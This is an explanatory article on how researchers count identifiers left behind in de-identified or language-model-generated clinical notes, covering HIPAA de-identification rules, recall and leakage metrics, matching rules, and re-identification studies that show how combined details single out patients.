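# Measuring protected health information left in de-identified or generated clinical text: occurrence and co-occurrence counts

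## Identifiers in clinical text and what counts as a leak

In United States law, protected health information (PHI) is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that also identifies the person. Clinical notes, the free text that doctors and nurses write in a patient's record, contain a lot of it. A hospital that wants to share notes with researchers can de-identify them by removing the identifying details, or it can release synthetic notes, which a language model writes to resemble real ones. Either kind of text may still contain a name, town or date that can be traced to a patient, and researchers count these to judge how safe a release is. Their studies usually use "PHI" to mean only the identifying strings.

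An invented discharge note shows what can stay behind. The original gives the patient's medical record number (MRN) along with the usual details:

> Margaret Ellison, 67, MRN 4471902, came to Harlow County Hospital on March 14, 2021 with chest pain. Dr. Anand placed one stent. She went home to Alder Falls, Ohio, on March 17. Call her husband Peter at 555-0142 with results.

De-identification software turns it into this:

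> [NAME], 67, MRN [ID], came to [HOSPITAL] on [DATE], 2021 with chest pain. Dr. [NAME] placed one stent. She went home to Alder Falls, Ohio, on [DATE]. Call her husband [NAME] at [PHONE] with results.

The software missed the town. A language model, given the original and told to write a similar note, produces something else:

> Carol Whitford is a 67-year-old woman who presented on March 14, 2021 with chest pressure. Angiography showed a narrowed artery, and the team placed one stent. She went home in good condition. Her daughter will call from 555-0187 to arrange follow-up.

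Here the admission date comes straight from Margaret Ellison's note. The name and the telephone number belong to nobody in it.

### The two legal routes to de-identification

The Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) does not restrict health information once its holder has de-identified it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, explains the two methods of de-identification it allows, Safe Harbor and expert determination, in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

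Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 categories of identifier that the holder must remove, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Fourteen of the categories need little interpretation: telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, health plan beneficiary numbers, account numbers, certificate and license numbers, vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses, IP addresses, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs. Names, places and dates come with conditions. The last category covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. HHS specifies what must be removed and what may stay as follows.

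| Kind of detail | Must go | May stay |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Names of the patient, relatives, employers and household members; the patient's initials | Names of doctors and other hospital staff |
| Places | Anything smaller than a state: street, city, county, precinct, ZIP code | The state; the first three digits of a ZIP code, if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people |
| Dates | The day and month of any date directly related to the patient, including dates of laboratory tests | The year, unless it reveals an age over 89 |
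| Ages | Exact ages over 89 | Ages up to 89; "90 or older" as a single group |
| Numbers | Whole numbers and parts of them, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number | A record code that the holder assigns without deriving it from patient information |

The regulators' commentary, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, allows ages under 90 to be given in months, days or even hours. But a birth year must be made less exact if it would reveal an age of 90 or more. For example, if a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, the released record must give the birth year as "on or before 1920", because the two years together reveal an age of about 100.

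In the sample note, "67", "2021", "Ohio" and "Dr. Anand" could all have stayed. Only "Alder Falls" breaks the rule, because "She went home to Alder Falls" shows that the patient lives there. The holder can sometimes keep a town name because nobody can tell what it refers to. HHS gives the example of intake notes with the stand-alone phrase "Newark, NJ", which might refer to the patient's address, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident.

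The list has no entry for sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or treatment, and none specifically for hospital names. Part of this gap is covered by a second condition, that the holder must have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. A hospital that knows a note describes the patient as a former president of the state university fails this test even if it has removed everything on the list. General awareness of published re-identification studies is not actual knowledge, so the condition covers obvious cases but not most subtle ones.

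Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training determines that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or together with other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who will receive the data and what other information they can get. One recognizable town left in one note fails the Safe Harbor standard, but an expert would weigh it as part of the overall risk and might still find that risk acceptable.

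HHS acknowledges that neither route brings the risk to zero. Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, distinguish de-identification, which hides explicit identifiers, from anonymization, which implies that nobody can link the data to the patient. They note that de-identification often falls far short of anonymization. Under European and British data protection law, de-identified records remain personal data and only anonymized records are exempt, as Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*.

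Researchers do not always use the Safe Harbor list to count leaks. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008), whose nursing notes still serve as a test set, also treated doctors' names and bare years as PHI. Its table of the HIPAA categories left out initials, which HHS later said are identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) follows Safe Harbor on dates and ages, so it does not treat a bare year or an age under 90 as PHI and counts flagging either as an error. Two studies can therefore report different numbers of leaks even when the software's output on the same notes is identical.

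### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

The 18 categories include both direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name or medical record number, usually identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, sometimes called an indirect identifier, does so only in combination with others. Many people are 67, many live in Alder Falls, and many went to hospital on March 14, 2021, but perhaps only one person fits all three. The distinction is not always clear. Ford and colleagues class address and date of birth as direct identifiers, though different people can have the same address or the same date of birth.

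Quasi-identifiers also include details too unusual to be on any list. Ford and colleagues mention a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Such details are more common in free text than in coded records, and software that looks for names and numbers is likely to miss them. To identify someone from such a detail, an intruder must already know something about the person or find it in another source.

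### How software finds and replaces identifiers

Automatic de-identification first detects identifiers and then replaces them. Older detectors rely on dictionaries and patterns. The program of Neamatullah and colleagues looked words up in lists of names and places, matched the formats of dates and telephone numbers, and used neighboring words such as "Dr." or "Street" as clues. Developers can adjust such rules quickly, but as Meystre and colleagues observed, they have to anticipate every format, including a date written 12.20.2001. Machine-learning systems learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Current tools add a general-purpose language model that reads the note and lists the identifiers it finds. Burkin runs several detectors side by side and replaces whatever any of them reports. On the half of the nursing notes that he used for tuning, patterns alone found 25.7%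 of the identifiers, a trained clinical recognizer found 87.0%, and a language model running on a local machine found 95.6%. The recognizer and the language model together found 98.7%, mostly because the recognizer caught place names that the language model had missed.

Calculating percentages like these requires a gold standard, which is a set of notes in which human annotators have marked the identifiers. Recall is the share of the marked identifiers that the software found. The sample note has nine identifiers, counting the doctor and the hospital, and the software caught eight. Precision is the share of the software's detections that were identifiers. Developers generally prioritize recall. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains that a missed identifier is a privacy breach, while an unnecessary deletion only removes clinical content. The same paper reports identifiers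 that were missing from the gold standards, so a perfect score does not prove that a note contains no identifiers.

Once the software has found an identifier, it can redact it, leaving a blank or a label such as [NAME], or replace it with a surrogate, which is an invented but realistic value. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) give a made-up example in *TIDE 2.0*. "Mr. John Smith" becomes "Mr. Flynn Singleton", the hospital gets a new name, and a visit on March 15, 2023 with a follow-up call on March 29 moves to March 25 and April 8. Both dates shift by ten days, which preserves the fourteen-day interval for anyone studying the course of an illness. Redaction would have removed that interval. Their software also gives a value the same surrogate wherever it occurs, so researchers can follow one patient from note to note.

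The choice affects how easily a reader can spot a missed identifier. "Alder Falls" is plainly a real place that the software overlooked if it appears among bracketed labels, but among surrogates it would look like another invented name. Researchers call this effect hiding in plain sight. Of two collections that recur in this field, MIMIC, a large database of US intensive-care records, has placeholders where the identifiers were, and the i2b2 2014 corpus, a standard test set of 1,304 clinical notes, has surrogates.

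### How language models generate notes

In *Robust Privacy amidst Innovation with Large Language Models*, Chuang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) generated clinical notes by putting real ones into the prompt. They used 9,817 discharge summaries from MIMIC and filled the placeholders with mock names, dates and numbers so that there were identifiers to leak. The prompt contained either the whole note, a "normalized" note stripped of all numbers and symbols, or only key phrases that an algorithm had extracted from the normalized note, in which case the model had to fill in the text between them. Every generated note has a known source, and an identifier can pass from the source to the generated note only if the prompt contains it or the model guesses it. Normalizing a note removes the digits from a date such as "March 14, 2021" but leaves names such as "Alder Falls" in the prompt, where they can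 still leak.

The other way is to fine-tune a model (continue its training) on a collection of real notes and then have it write new ones. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on the i2b2 2014 corpus under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can influence the result. They compared these models with a baseline fine-tuned without that limit. With fine-tuning, identifiers reach the generated notes through the model's weights, so a note may repeat a name from any record in the training collection, even one unrelated to the case it describes. A checker therefore has to compare each note with the whole collection.

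### Three events that share the name "leakage"

Authors use "leak" for three different things, and the sample notes contain all of them.

"Alder Falls" in the de-identified version is a missed identifier. It was in the original, it is true of the patient, and the surrounding text is the patient's own medical history. Burkin counts an identifier as leaked when no detector flags any part of it, and Posada and colleagues treat each miss as a disclosure. The note already links the identifier to the diagnosis, so a reader only needs a way to identify the person from it.

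The date "March 14, 2021" in the generated version is a copied identifier, a case of what Sarkar and colleagues call "reappearance". The string is real, but the text around it may not be, since the model could have changed the diagnosis or merged several patients. The copied identifier can still cause harm. Sarkar and colleagues imagine an insurance broker who knows that a Mr. X entered hospital on March 12 and finds a synthetic note with that name and date, which says he has Alzheimer's disease. If the model took the diagnosis from the same record, the broker has learned private medical information about Mr. X. Otherwise, the broker has a false belief about a real person, which could also raise his premium.

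Copying is also harder to establish than a miss, because text can match a patient's record without having been copied from it. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 identifiable notes and prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details. Of the output that matched the patient's notes word for word, 36% was template language such as section headings and stock negative findings. A correct diagnosis can also be a guess based on age and sex, so they compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not.

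"Carol Whitford" and her telephone number are invented identifiers, which have the form of PHI but belong to no patient in the source. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 articles, describes a study in which a model trained on raw notes produced realistic identities. The study's researchers suggested that the invented names might naturally protect real ones, much as surrogates do. The reviewers still thought it safer to de-identify the notes before training. An invented name can match a living person by chance, but the note then reveals nothing that a hospital knew about that person.

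Distinguishing copied strings from invented ones requires comparing the generated text with its source, and it is not always clear from published methods whether this was done. Chuang and colleagues scanned their synthetic notes "using known PHI categories" and counted each category once per note. It is unclear from this description whether any date counted or only one that matched the source. In the generated note above, a search for anything that looks like a name, a full date or a telephone number would find three categories of PHI, while a search for Margaret Ellison's own details would find one.

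## How occurrences are counted

Suppose a hospital runs de-identification software on ten notes, two from each of five patients. Each note contains ten mentions of identifiers, a mention being a single appearance of an identifier in the text, so the software has 100 mentions to find. It misses seven:

- Note 1 keeps the patient's surname, twice, and a date.
- Note 2 keeps a date.
- Note 3 keeps a town and a date.
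- Note 4 keeps a town.

Occurrences can be counted in units ranging from a single character to a patient, and the choice of unit changes the reported result. For the same set of notes, a hospital can truthfully report that its de-identification software found 93% of the identifiers or that 40% of the notes still contain at least one.

The table shows the usual measures for the ten notes. Some of these measures require further facts about the original notes. The 100 mentions total 160 words, including 12 in the seven missed mentions. The 100 mentions contain 60 distinct values, counting each value once per note. All ten notes had names and dates, but only five had towns.

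| Unit | Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or character | Token or character recall | Identifier words (or characters) found ÷ all identifier words (or characters) | 148/160 = 92.5% of words |
| Mention | Micro-averaged recall | Mentions found ÷ all mentions | 93/100 = 93% |
| Mention, under any label | Masking recall | Mentions flagged as any kind of identifier ÷ all mentions | 93/100 = 93% |
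| Distinct value | All-or-nothing recall by value | Values with every mention found ÷ all distinct values | 54/60 = 90% |
| Category in a note | All-or-nothing recall by document | Notes with every mention of the category found ÷ notes that contained the category | Names 9/10 = 90%, dates 7/10 = 70%, towns 3/5 = 60% |
| Category in a note | Occurrence rate | Notes that still contain the category ÷ all notes | Names 10%, dates 30%, towns 20% |
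| Note | Share of notes with any leak | Notes with at least one residual identifier ÷ all notes | 4/10 = 40% |
| Patient | Share of patients with any leak | Patients with at least one leaking note ÷ all patients | 40% to 80%, depending on whose notes leak |

### Mentions, words and characters

Most evaluations count mentions. *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the measures in use and found that micro-averaged recall was the most common. This measure pools the mentions from all notes before dividing. A macro-average computes recall separately for each category or each note and averages the results. Averaging over the ten notes also gives 93%, because every note has the same number of mentions. The two figures can differ when notes are of unequal length. A short note whose only identifier is missed has a recall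 of 0%, and it counts as much in the average as a note with fifty identifiers. Recall is undefined for a note that never had an identifier. El Emam and Hou, in *Your Most Valuable Data is Trapped in Text*, give this instability as the reason macro-averages are less common.

Pooling has a weakness too, since high recall on a common category can hide low recall on a rare one. Scaiano and colleagues imagine 1,000 documents that all contain a first name, only ten of which also contain a last name. A tool that finds 999 first names and two last names has a pooled recall of 1,001 out of 1,010, or 99%, even though it missed eight of the ten last names.

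A scorer also has to decide whether the software must put an identifier in the right category. Scaiano and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary for privacy, because removing "James" protects the patient equally whether the software took it for a first name or a last name. Masking recall therefore counts an identifier as found if the software flagged it under any category. If the software found five hospital names in the ten notes but labeled them as people, masking recall would still be 93%, while recall requiring the right label would be 88%. The gap can be much larger. When Scaiano and colleagues ran a rule-based tool on the i2b2 2006 corpus, an older test set of discharge summaries, recall for quasi-identifiers as a group was 0.16 with the right label and 0.85 with any label.

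Counting words or characters gives credit for partial removal. If the software deletes "Alder" and leaves "Falls", it gets credit for one of the two words. Counting this way also gives long identifiers more weight than short ones, so a street address counts for more than a surname.

All these forms of recall require a gold standard. Without one, a reader can still count the identifiers left in the output and divide by the length of the text. Neamatullah and colleagues counted 78 missed identifiers in 1,836 nursing notes, or one for every 3,800 words. Of the 78, 49 were first, last or full names. Their recall figure for the same notes, 0.94, was only an estimate.

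### Distinct values and all-or-nothing recall

El Emam and Hou describe a note in which "Ana Liu" appears three times and the software finds two of the mentions. Recall by mention is 67%, but anyone who reads the note can still see the name. They therefore count a distinct value as found only if the software found every mention of it, which makes recall for "Ana Liu" 0%. Further copies of an exposed value reveal nothing new, so the two surnames in note 1 count as one leak.

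*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), which uses court judgments, applies the same rule to entities. All expressions that refer to one person or thing count as one entity, so a missed "Ms. Liu" would expose the same entity as a missed "Ana Liu". The benchmark computes recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers.

Scaiano and colleagues extend the rule to whole documents. Their all-or-nothing recall for a category is the share of documents in which the software found every instance of it. In their example, 100 documents contain 250 mentions of patients' last names, and a tool that finds 230 of them has a recall of 92%. If the 20 missed mentions are in 20 different documents, only 80 documents have no misses, and all-or-nothing recall is 80%. The gap between the two measures was far greater on the i2b2 2006 corpus.

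| i2b2 2006 corpus | ID numbers | Names | All direct identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by mention | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All-or-nothing recall | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

A document counts as clean in the last column only if the tool has removed every ID number, name and other direct identifier. Each added category gives a document another way to fail, so all-or-nothing recall cannot rise as the list grows. Recall by mention can stay level or rise if the tool handles the new category well.

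The measure treats one leaked direct identifier as enough to identify the patient. Scaiano and colleagues base their model of re-identification risk on the same assumption. They acknowledge that the name "James" alone would not identify anyone, but defend the assumption as deliberately cautious.

The gap is smaller in more recent systems but still substantial. In *RedactOR*, Singh, Dzialo and colleagues (2025) compared six systems on 100 notes from the i2b2 2014 corpus. Their own system, which prompts a language model to list the identifiers over two passes, had a recall of 0.95 by mention and an all-or-nothing recall of 0.79. Amazon's commercial service scored 0.94 and 0.75, and John Snow Labs' scored 0.99 and 0.90, so the two commercial services differed more on all-or-nothing recall than on recall by mention. Amazon's service found 92% of dates, but its all-or-nothing recall for dates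 was only 0.60.

Arithmetic accounts for much of the gap. If software misses each mention with a probability of 7%, independently of the others, a note with ten mentions has a 48% chance (0.93^10) of having none missed, so about 52% of such notes would leak. For a given recall, fewer notes leak when the misses cluster. Only 40% leak in the ten-note example because three of the seven misses fall in note 1 and two in note 3.

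The number of identifiers per note matters just as much. Burkin's most sensitive configuration missed 10 of 889 identifiers in 1,307 nursing notes, a recall of 98.9%. Many of those notes had no identifiers, and at most 0.8% of all 1,307 can have leaked one. He also tested it on 494 discharge summaries, whose placeholders he had filled with an average of 59 invented identifiers per summary. Recall was not much lower, at 95.3%, but the software left an average of nearly three identifiers in each summary.

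### Occurrence rates, notes and patients

The denominator of an occurrence rate is all the released notes, while the denominator of all-or-nothing recall is only the notes that originally contained the category. In the example, 20% of the released notes contain a town, but the software failed in two of the five notes that originally had towns, a failure rate of 40%. A researcher needs the 20% to know how common towns are in the release, and a developer needs the 40% to know how well the software removes them.

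Recall and the occurrence rate can differ widely when identifiers are rare. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* tested software on 5,042 reports of suspected side effects of medicines. Only 71 reports contained names, and the software left at least part of a name in 13 of them. The study reports this as a recall of 82% by report, while the occurrence rate across all 5,042 reports is 0.3%. Expert reviewers judged that three of the 13 leaks involved a direct or indirect identifier, and that the other ten, which included initials and part of a name, could not be used to identify a person.

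Recall is not a natural measure for notes that a language model has written from scratch, because the task is not to find identifiers in an existing text. The occurrence rate still works, and Chuang and colleagues use this kind of count.

Occurrence rates can add up to more than the share of notes with any leak. In the example they sum to 60%, but only 40% of the notes leak, because notes 1 and 3 each contain two categories. From the three rates alone, a reader could conclude that the share is between 30% (if every leaking note contained a date) and 60% (if no note contained two categories).

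The share of notes with any leak raises the same question about the denominator. Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026), in *LeakageBench*, a test set of 500 images of business documents, define it as

DocLeak = (number of pages in D with at least one missed identifier) ÷ (number of pages in D),

where D contains only the pages that had an identifier to miss. The best system they tested, GPT-5.5 with a tool for inspecting the image, leaked a direct identifier or a reference number on 96.8% of such pages. That figure overstates the exposure somewhat. The scoring counts an identifier as missed if the model drew a box in the right place but gave it the wrong type, although the box would have hidden the text.

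A leakage rate also ignores unnecessary deletions, so a program that deleted everything would get a perfect score of zero. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, therefore measured both kinds of error when they tested software for Greek clinical text on 500 synthetic discharge summaries. The software removed 96.6% of the 7,937 identifiers and damaged 2.8% of the clinical details they checked, such as diagnoses and drug names. However, 42.0% of the summaries still contained at least one identifier.

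The leakage rate for these summaries is 42%, 10% or 0.6%, depending on which remnants count. Of the 271 residual identifiers, 199 concerned a hospital, mostly its name or address in the letterhead. Rorris and colleagues point out that Safe Harbor does not require removing these. Only 10.4% of the summaries kept anything linked to the patient, and most of these remnants were fragments, such as a month and year in the medical history. Three summaries (0.6%) kept a complete value, which was a relative's telephone number in two and a companion's surname in one. No patient's own full name, date of birth or telephone number remained.

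Counting by patient combines all the notes that belong to one person. In the ten-note example, if notes 1 and 2 belong to one patient and notes 3 and 4 to another, two of the five patients are exposed, or 40%. If the four notes belong to four different patients, the share is 80%.

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, inserted invented identifiers into 400 German discharge letters from 270 patients, then counted missed identifiers by mention, letter and patient. A combination of 13 detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people, which exposed one letter and one patient. Across all types of identifier that the software was supposed to replace, 9.5% of the letters and 13.3% of the patients still had at least one identifier exposed. The share is higher for patients because a single exposed letter is enough to expose a patient who has several. These figures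 exclude dates, which the software kept unchanged by design.

### How matching rules change the count

Every measure so far depends on a rule for deciding when the software has found an identifier. The decision is easy when the software flags exactly the words that the annotators marked, but it often flags too much or too little. El Emam and Hou compare five rules on two sentences. In "Follow up with Dr. Ana Lee tomorrow", the annotators marked "Ana Lee" and the software flagged "Dr. Ana Lee". In "Spoke with Alicinia Chen", the annotators marked the full name and the software flagged only "Alicinia".

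| Matching rule | "Dr. Ana Lee" flagged for "Ana Lee" | "Alicinia" flagged for "Alicinia Chen" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, including spaces | Recall 7/7, precision 7/11 | Recall 8/13, precision 8/8 |
| Overlap of at least half | Found | Found |
| Exact span | Missed | Missed |
| Full containment: the flagged text must cover the whole identifier | Found | Missed |
| Asymmetric containment: as above for recall, but for precision the flagged text must lie inside the identifier | Found, but counts as an error in precision | Missed, but counts as correct in precision |

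For the two names together, recall is 75% by characters, 100% by overlap, 0% by exact span and 50% under either containment rule. Full containment best reflects the privacy risk. The exact rule counts the name in the first sentence as missed because "Dr." was removed with it, although removing the title exposes nobody. The overlap rule counts the name in the second sentence as found even though the surname "Chen" remains in the text.

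An overlap rule can hide how much of an identifier a tool misses. In Burkin's results on the discharge summaries, Philter, an open-source tool based mainly on rules, at least partly covered 99.4% of the identifiers but covered only 83.3% of their characters. Burkin's most sensitive configuration at least partly covered fewer identifiers, 95.3%, but covered 97.1% of the characters, so Philter is safer by the overlap measure but clearly less safe by character coverage.

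Heider and Meystre (2024), in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, found a similar problem when they ran six tools on four collections of notes. Neamatullah and colleagues' program had the worst scores for names when a match had to contain the whole name, but did better when any overlap was enough, because it usually detected a name but flagged too little of it. Heider and Meystre also observe that most earlier studies do not give such details of their scoring, so readers often cannot tell which matching rule was used to calculate a published recall.

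Rorris and colleagues count an identifier as removed only if no whole word of it survives. This strict rule partly explains why so many of their summaries leaked identifiers. In 108 of the 141 cases where a hospital name remained, only a fragment was left. The rule catches every partly removed surname, but it also counts fragments that identify nothing.

### Choosing a model by its leakage rate

Developers can also choose between models by comparing the share of notes that leak identifiers. Brundage (2026) did this in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*. Veterinary notes fall outside HIPAA, but they contain the names of owners and clinicians, and few annotated ones are available for training. Brundage trained three small language models to detect identifiers, using 1,249 real notes and up to 10,382 synthetic ones, and tested them on 3,750 other real notes. He ranked them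 by document-level leakage rate, the share of notes with at least one missed identifier, and used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as a secondary measure. An identifier counted as missed if no detection with the right label overlapped it. Only 1,085 of the 3,750 test notes contained identifiers, so a model that found nothing would have had a leakage rate of just 28.9%.

PetBERT, which its developers had already trained on veterinary notes, was the best of the three models. Its leakage rate was 6.32% after Brundage trained it further on the real notes alone, and 4.02% after he added enough synthetic notes to make up about 90% of the training set. At the lower rate, about 151 notes leaked protected health information, or 14% of the notes that contained any. With the same mixture, the leakage rate was 5.92% for a second veterinary model and 9.01% for a model trained on human hospital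 records.

Much of PetBERT's improvement came from longer training. The synthetic notes were added to the real ones, so the model also trained for more steps. When Brundage kept the number of steps constant, the leakage rate was almost the same with no synthetic notes (3.50%), with half (3.43%) and with 90% (3.44%). The rate for real notes alone ranged from 3.50% to 6.32% depending on the training schedule, and Brundage cautions against comparing rates across schedules.

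Synthetic notes were also a poor substitute for real ones. With the total number of training notes fixed, the share of notes that leaked rose by half, from 3.64% when all the training notes were real to 5.45% when only 5% were. F1 fell only from 0.847 to 0.820, so a developer who tracked F1 alone would have seen little change.

In another experiment, Brundage varied the share of synthetic notes that contained identifiers, and the model with the highest F1 did not have the lowest leakage. F1 was highest, at 0.888, when none of the notes contained identifiers, because the model then raised fewer false alarms. Leakage was lowest, at 3.09%, when all of them did, compared with 3.39% when none did. The difference in leakage is only about 11 notes and is close to the variation between training runs in his other experiments.

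## Why identifiers that occur together matter, and how co-occurrence is measured

Occurrence rates are the same whether a date and a town remain in one note or in two, but having both in one note is usually worse for the patient. Each detail rules out the people it does not fit, and with enough details only one person is left. An intruder can put a name to the note through linkage, which means matching its details to the same details next to a name in another source, such as a voter list or a news report.

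### How few details single a person out

*Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* describes how Sweeney tested in 1997 whether birth date, sex and ZIP code could together identify a person. Massachusetts planned to share medical data on state employees without names or addresses, but with each person's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. There are about 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex (365 days × 2 sexes × 78 years), while an average ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents, so many residents would be the only person in their ZIP code with their birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked up the governor, William Weld. He was the only voter with his birth date, sex and ZIP code, and only one record in the medical data had the same three values.

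Two studies extended the calculation to the whole country, estimating the share of Americans who are unique, meaning that nobody else has the same combination of details. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used the 1990 census, and *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used the 2000 census.

| Details known, in addition to sex | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
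|---|---|---|
| ZIP code and full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| ZIP code and year of birth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| County and full birth date | 18.1% | 14.8% |

Golle could not fully explain the gap between 87% and 63%, and his own figure for 1990 was 61%. The counting rules probably account for some of it. Sweeney compared the number of people in each age group in a ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. If there were at least as many combinations as people, she counted the whole group as unique, although some of them would share a birthday. Golle estimated how many would. In the median case for people under 50, about 200 people have the same sex, ZIP code and birth year. Sweeney's rule could count all 200 as unique, but by Golle's formula only about 116 have a birthday that no one else in the group shares.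 Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, describes 87% as an upper limit.

People who are not unique may still share their identifiers with only a few others. Golle estimates that 14.8% of Americans are unique by county, sex and full birth date, but 43.6% are in groups of five or fewer.

Studies in two other countries found that almost everyone was unique. *A Study on the Re-Identifiability of Dutch Citizens* (Koot, van ’t Noordende and de Laat, 2010) analyzed the registry records of 2.77 million people in 15 Dutch municipalities, which were not a random sample. Of these people, 99.4% were unique by full postal code, birth date and sex. A full Dutch postal code covers a street or part of one, with a median of 35 residents. The four-digit version covers a much larger area, but the number of people who share the same details still falls quickly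 as more details are added.

| Details known | Median number of people who share them |
|---|---|
| Four-digit postal code | 7,090 |
| Four-digit postal code and sex | 3,536 |
| Four-digit postal code, sex, month and year of birth | 3 |
| Four-digit postal code, sex and full birth date | 1 |

*The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* (El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2011) used health insurance records for 928,708 Montreal residents, about a quarter of the population, to estimate that almost 98% of Montrealers had a unique combination of full postal code, birth date and sex.

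### From a unique combination to a name

A combination of details can be unique to one person without revealing who that person is. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the exact amounts of the last five transactions on a credit account, which may well be unique but identify the account holder only to someone who already has the banking records. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) summarizes a test on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 of whom had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

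For the Washington State study, Sweeney paid $50 for the state's records of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. The records gave no names but included each patient's sex, age in months, ZIP code, hospital, diagnoses and month of discharge. She found local newspaper reports about 81 people whose hospital stays that year should have been in the data. The reports typically gave a name, age, home town, hospital and kind of accident, and public records supplied birth dates and ZIP codes. Of the 81, 35 (43%) matched exactly one hospital record, 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none. A journalist telephoned some of the 35, and all eight patients he reached confirmed that the record was theirs.

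A record could be matched even when some details were wrong. A newspaper reported that a 61-year-old man from Soap Lake was thrown from his motorcycle and taken to Lincoln Hospital. The state's data listed him as 60 and at a different hospital. No record matched every detail in the report, but exactly one matched when Sweeney's program ignored the age and the hospital. Ten of the 35 matched records mentioned potentially sensitive matters such as drug dependency or venereal disease, although most of the ten concerned traffic accidents.

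Washington later restricted the detailed data to applicants who pass a review. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the exercise in two other states and found unique matches for 69 of 244 people in Maine and 16 of 47 in Vermont. When they reduced the data to the Safe Harbor standard, eight matches remained in Maine (3.2%) and five in Vermont (10.6%). Making dates and places less exact removed most of the matches, but age, sex and diagnosis could still be enough for a unique match.

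All these studies used tables of coded data, but clinical notes contain the same kinds of detail in sentences. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* argues that, for children with cancer, the name of a specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a patient after software has removed all the usual identifiers.

### Counting categories in the same note

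The frequency of a combination cannot be worked out from the frequencies of its parts. For example, in Sweeney's table of 12 patients, six are Black and six are white, and seven are men and five are women, but only one is a white woman. Unique combinations become more likely as variables are added. Simon and colleagues point out that 20 yes-or-no variables define more than a million possible combinations, so even a database with millions of records will have many combinations that occur only once.

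Leaks with the same occurrence rates can also be distributed differently across notes. In the ten-note example, note 1 keeps a surname and a date, note 2 a date, note 3 a town and a date, and note 4 a town, so two of the ten notes contain two categories. Suppose the software had instead removed the dates from notes 1 and 3 but missed one date each in notes 5 and 6. The occurrence rates would still be 10% for names, 30% for dates and 20% for towns, but six notes would leak instead of four, and none would contain two categories. Now suppose the original example is unchanged except that the town in note 3 appears in note 1 instead. The rates are again the same and four notes still leak, but one of them now contains a name, a date and a town.

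| Number of notes | Original leaks | Leaks spread out | Town moved to note 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With a date | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With a town | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With no category | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| With one category | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| With two categories | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With three categories | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last four rows give the simplest measure of co-occurrence, the number of categories per note. It has to be reported as a distribution, because the average always equals the sum of the occurrence rates and is therefore 0.6 categories per note in all three cases. The share of notes with any leak can even rise as co-occurrence falls. Here it rises from 40% to 60% when the leaks are spread out so that no note combines two categories.

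A pairwise table shows which categories occur together. For the original leaks it looks like this, with the total for each category on the diagonal:

| | Names | Dates | Towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dates | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Towns | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Pair counts do not show, however, how often three or more categories occur in the same note. Suppose three notes still contain identifiers, one with a name and a date, one with a date and a town, and one with a name and a town. Each category occurs in two notes and each pair in one. These counts would be the same if one note contained all three categories and three other notes each contained a different one. A study that reports only pairs can therefore miss the most revealing notes, so it should also report the number of categories per note.

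### What category rates can reveal about co-occurrence

Many studies publish only a rate for each category. These rates set limits on the joint frequency. If a share p of the notes contains category A and a share q contains category B, the share containing both lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

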